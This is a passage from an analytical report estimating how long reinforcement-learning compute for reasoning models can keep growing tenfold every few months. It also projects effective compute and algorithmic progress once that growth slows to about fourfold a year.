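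The time this takes depends on the starting gap. Epoch AI put the reinforcement learning compute for DeepSeek-R1 at about 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of what its base model's pretraining took. The largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶, so the gap was at least 170-fold, or 2.2 factors of ten. Tenfold growth every four months is three factors of ten a year, while fourfold growth in the largest runs is 0.6. The gap therefore closes after

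2.2 / (3 − 0.6) = 0.9 years

or about 11 months. It takes 8 months if each tenfold increase takes three months, and 15 months if each takes five. Companies hadn't published the figures for o1 or o3, and other models' figures varied enormously: Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ operations, partly because it had first learned from another reasoning model's answers. Epoch AI concluded that growth might slow within about a year.

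Ord's estimate that leading companies were spending nearly equal amounts on reinforcement learning and pretraining by late 2025 fits this timetable. With half of the training budget already going to reinforcement learning, shifting the rest could at most double reinforcement learning spending. Fourfold growth is therefore a more reasonable assumption for late 2026 than tenfold growth every few months, though this is an inference from Ord's estimate, not a measurement of current spending.

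With fourfold growth in compute and Dorner's Atari rates, effective compute (computation multiplied by efficiency) grows by

4 × 1.6 = 6.4 to 4 × 2.3 = 9.2 times a year

This treats every saved sample as saved compute, so it is a high-end estimate unless greater research effort has raised the pace. In the earlier example, four training passes halved the number of answers but cut GPU time by only an eighth. If all progress were like that, doubling sample efficiency each year would raise the annual growth in effective compute only from 4 times to about 4.6 times. With the adjusted central factor of 1.5, effective compute grows about sixfold a year.

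When compute grows more slowly, algorithms account for a larger share of the growth in effective compute. When compute was growing 1,000-fold a year (tenfold every four months), Atari-like progress would have supplied only 6% to 11% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows fourfold a year, the same progress would supply 25% to 38%.

Neither part is guaranteed. Epoch AI warned that developers might run out of suitable problems before compute, and that the experiments needed to choose problems and methods could cost far more than the final training run. It also said that better algorithms and data might have produced most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slows.

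Algorithmic progress may also slow when growth in compute does. Tadepalli cites a measure of research effort that gives experimental compute two thirds of the weight and staff one third. With compute spending growing 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, the natural logarithm of effort rises by 1.15 a year. If compute stopped growing and staff growth continued, that would fall to 0.28. With the same return to effort, the central estimate of algorithmic progress would eventually drop from 1.5-fold a year to about 1.1-fold, unless developers moved compute from training runs to experiments.
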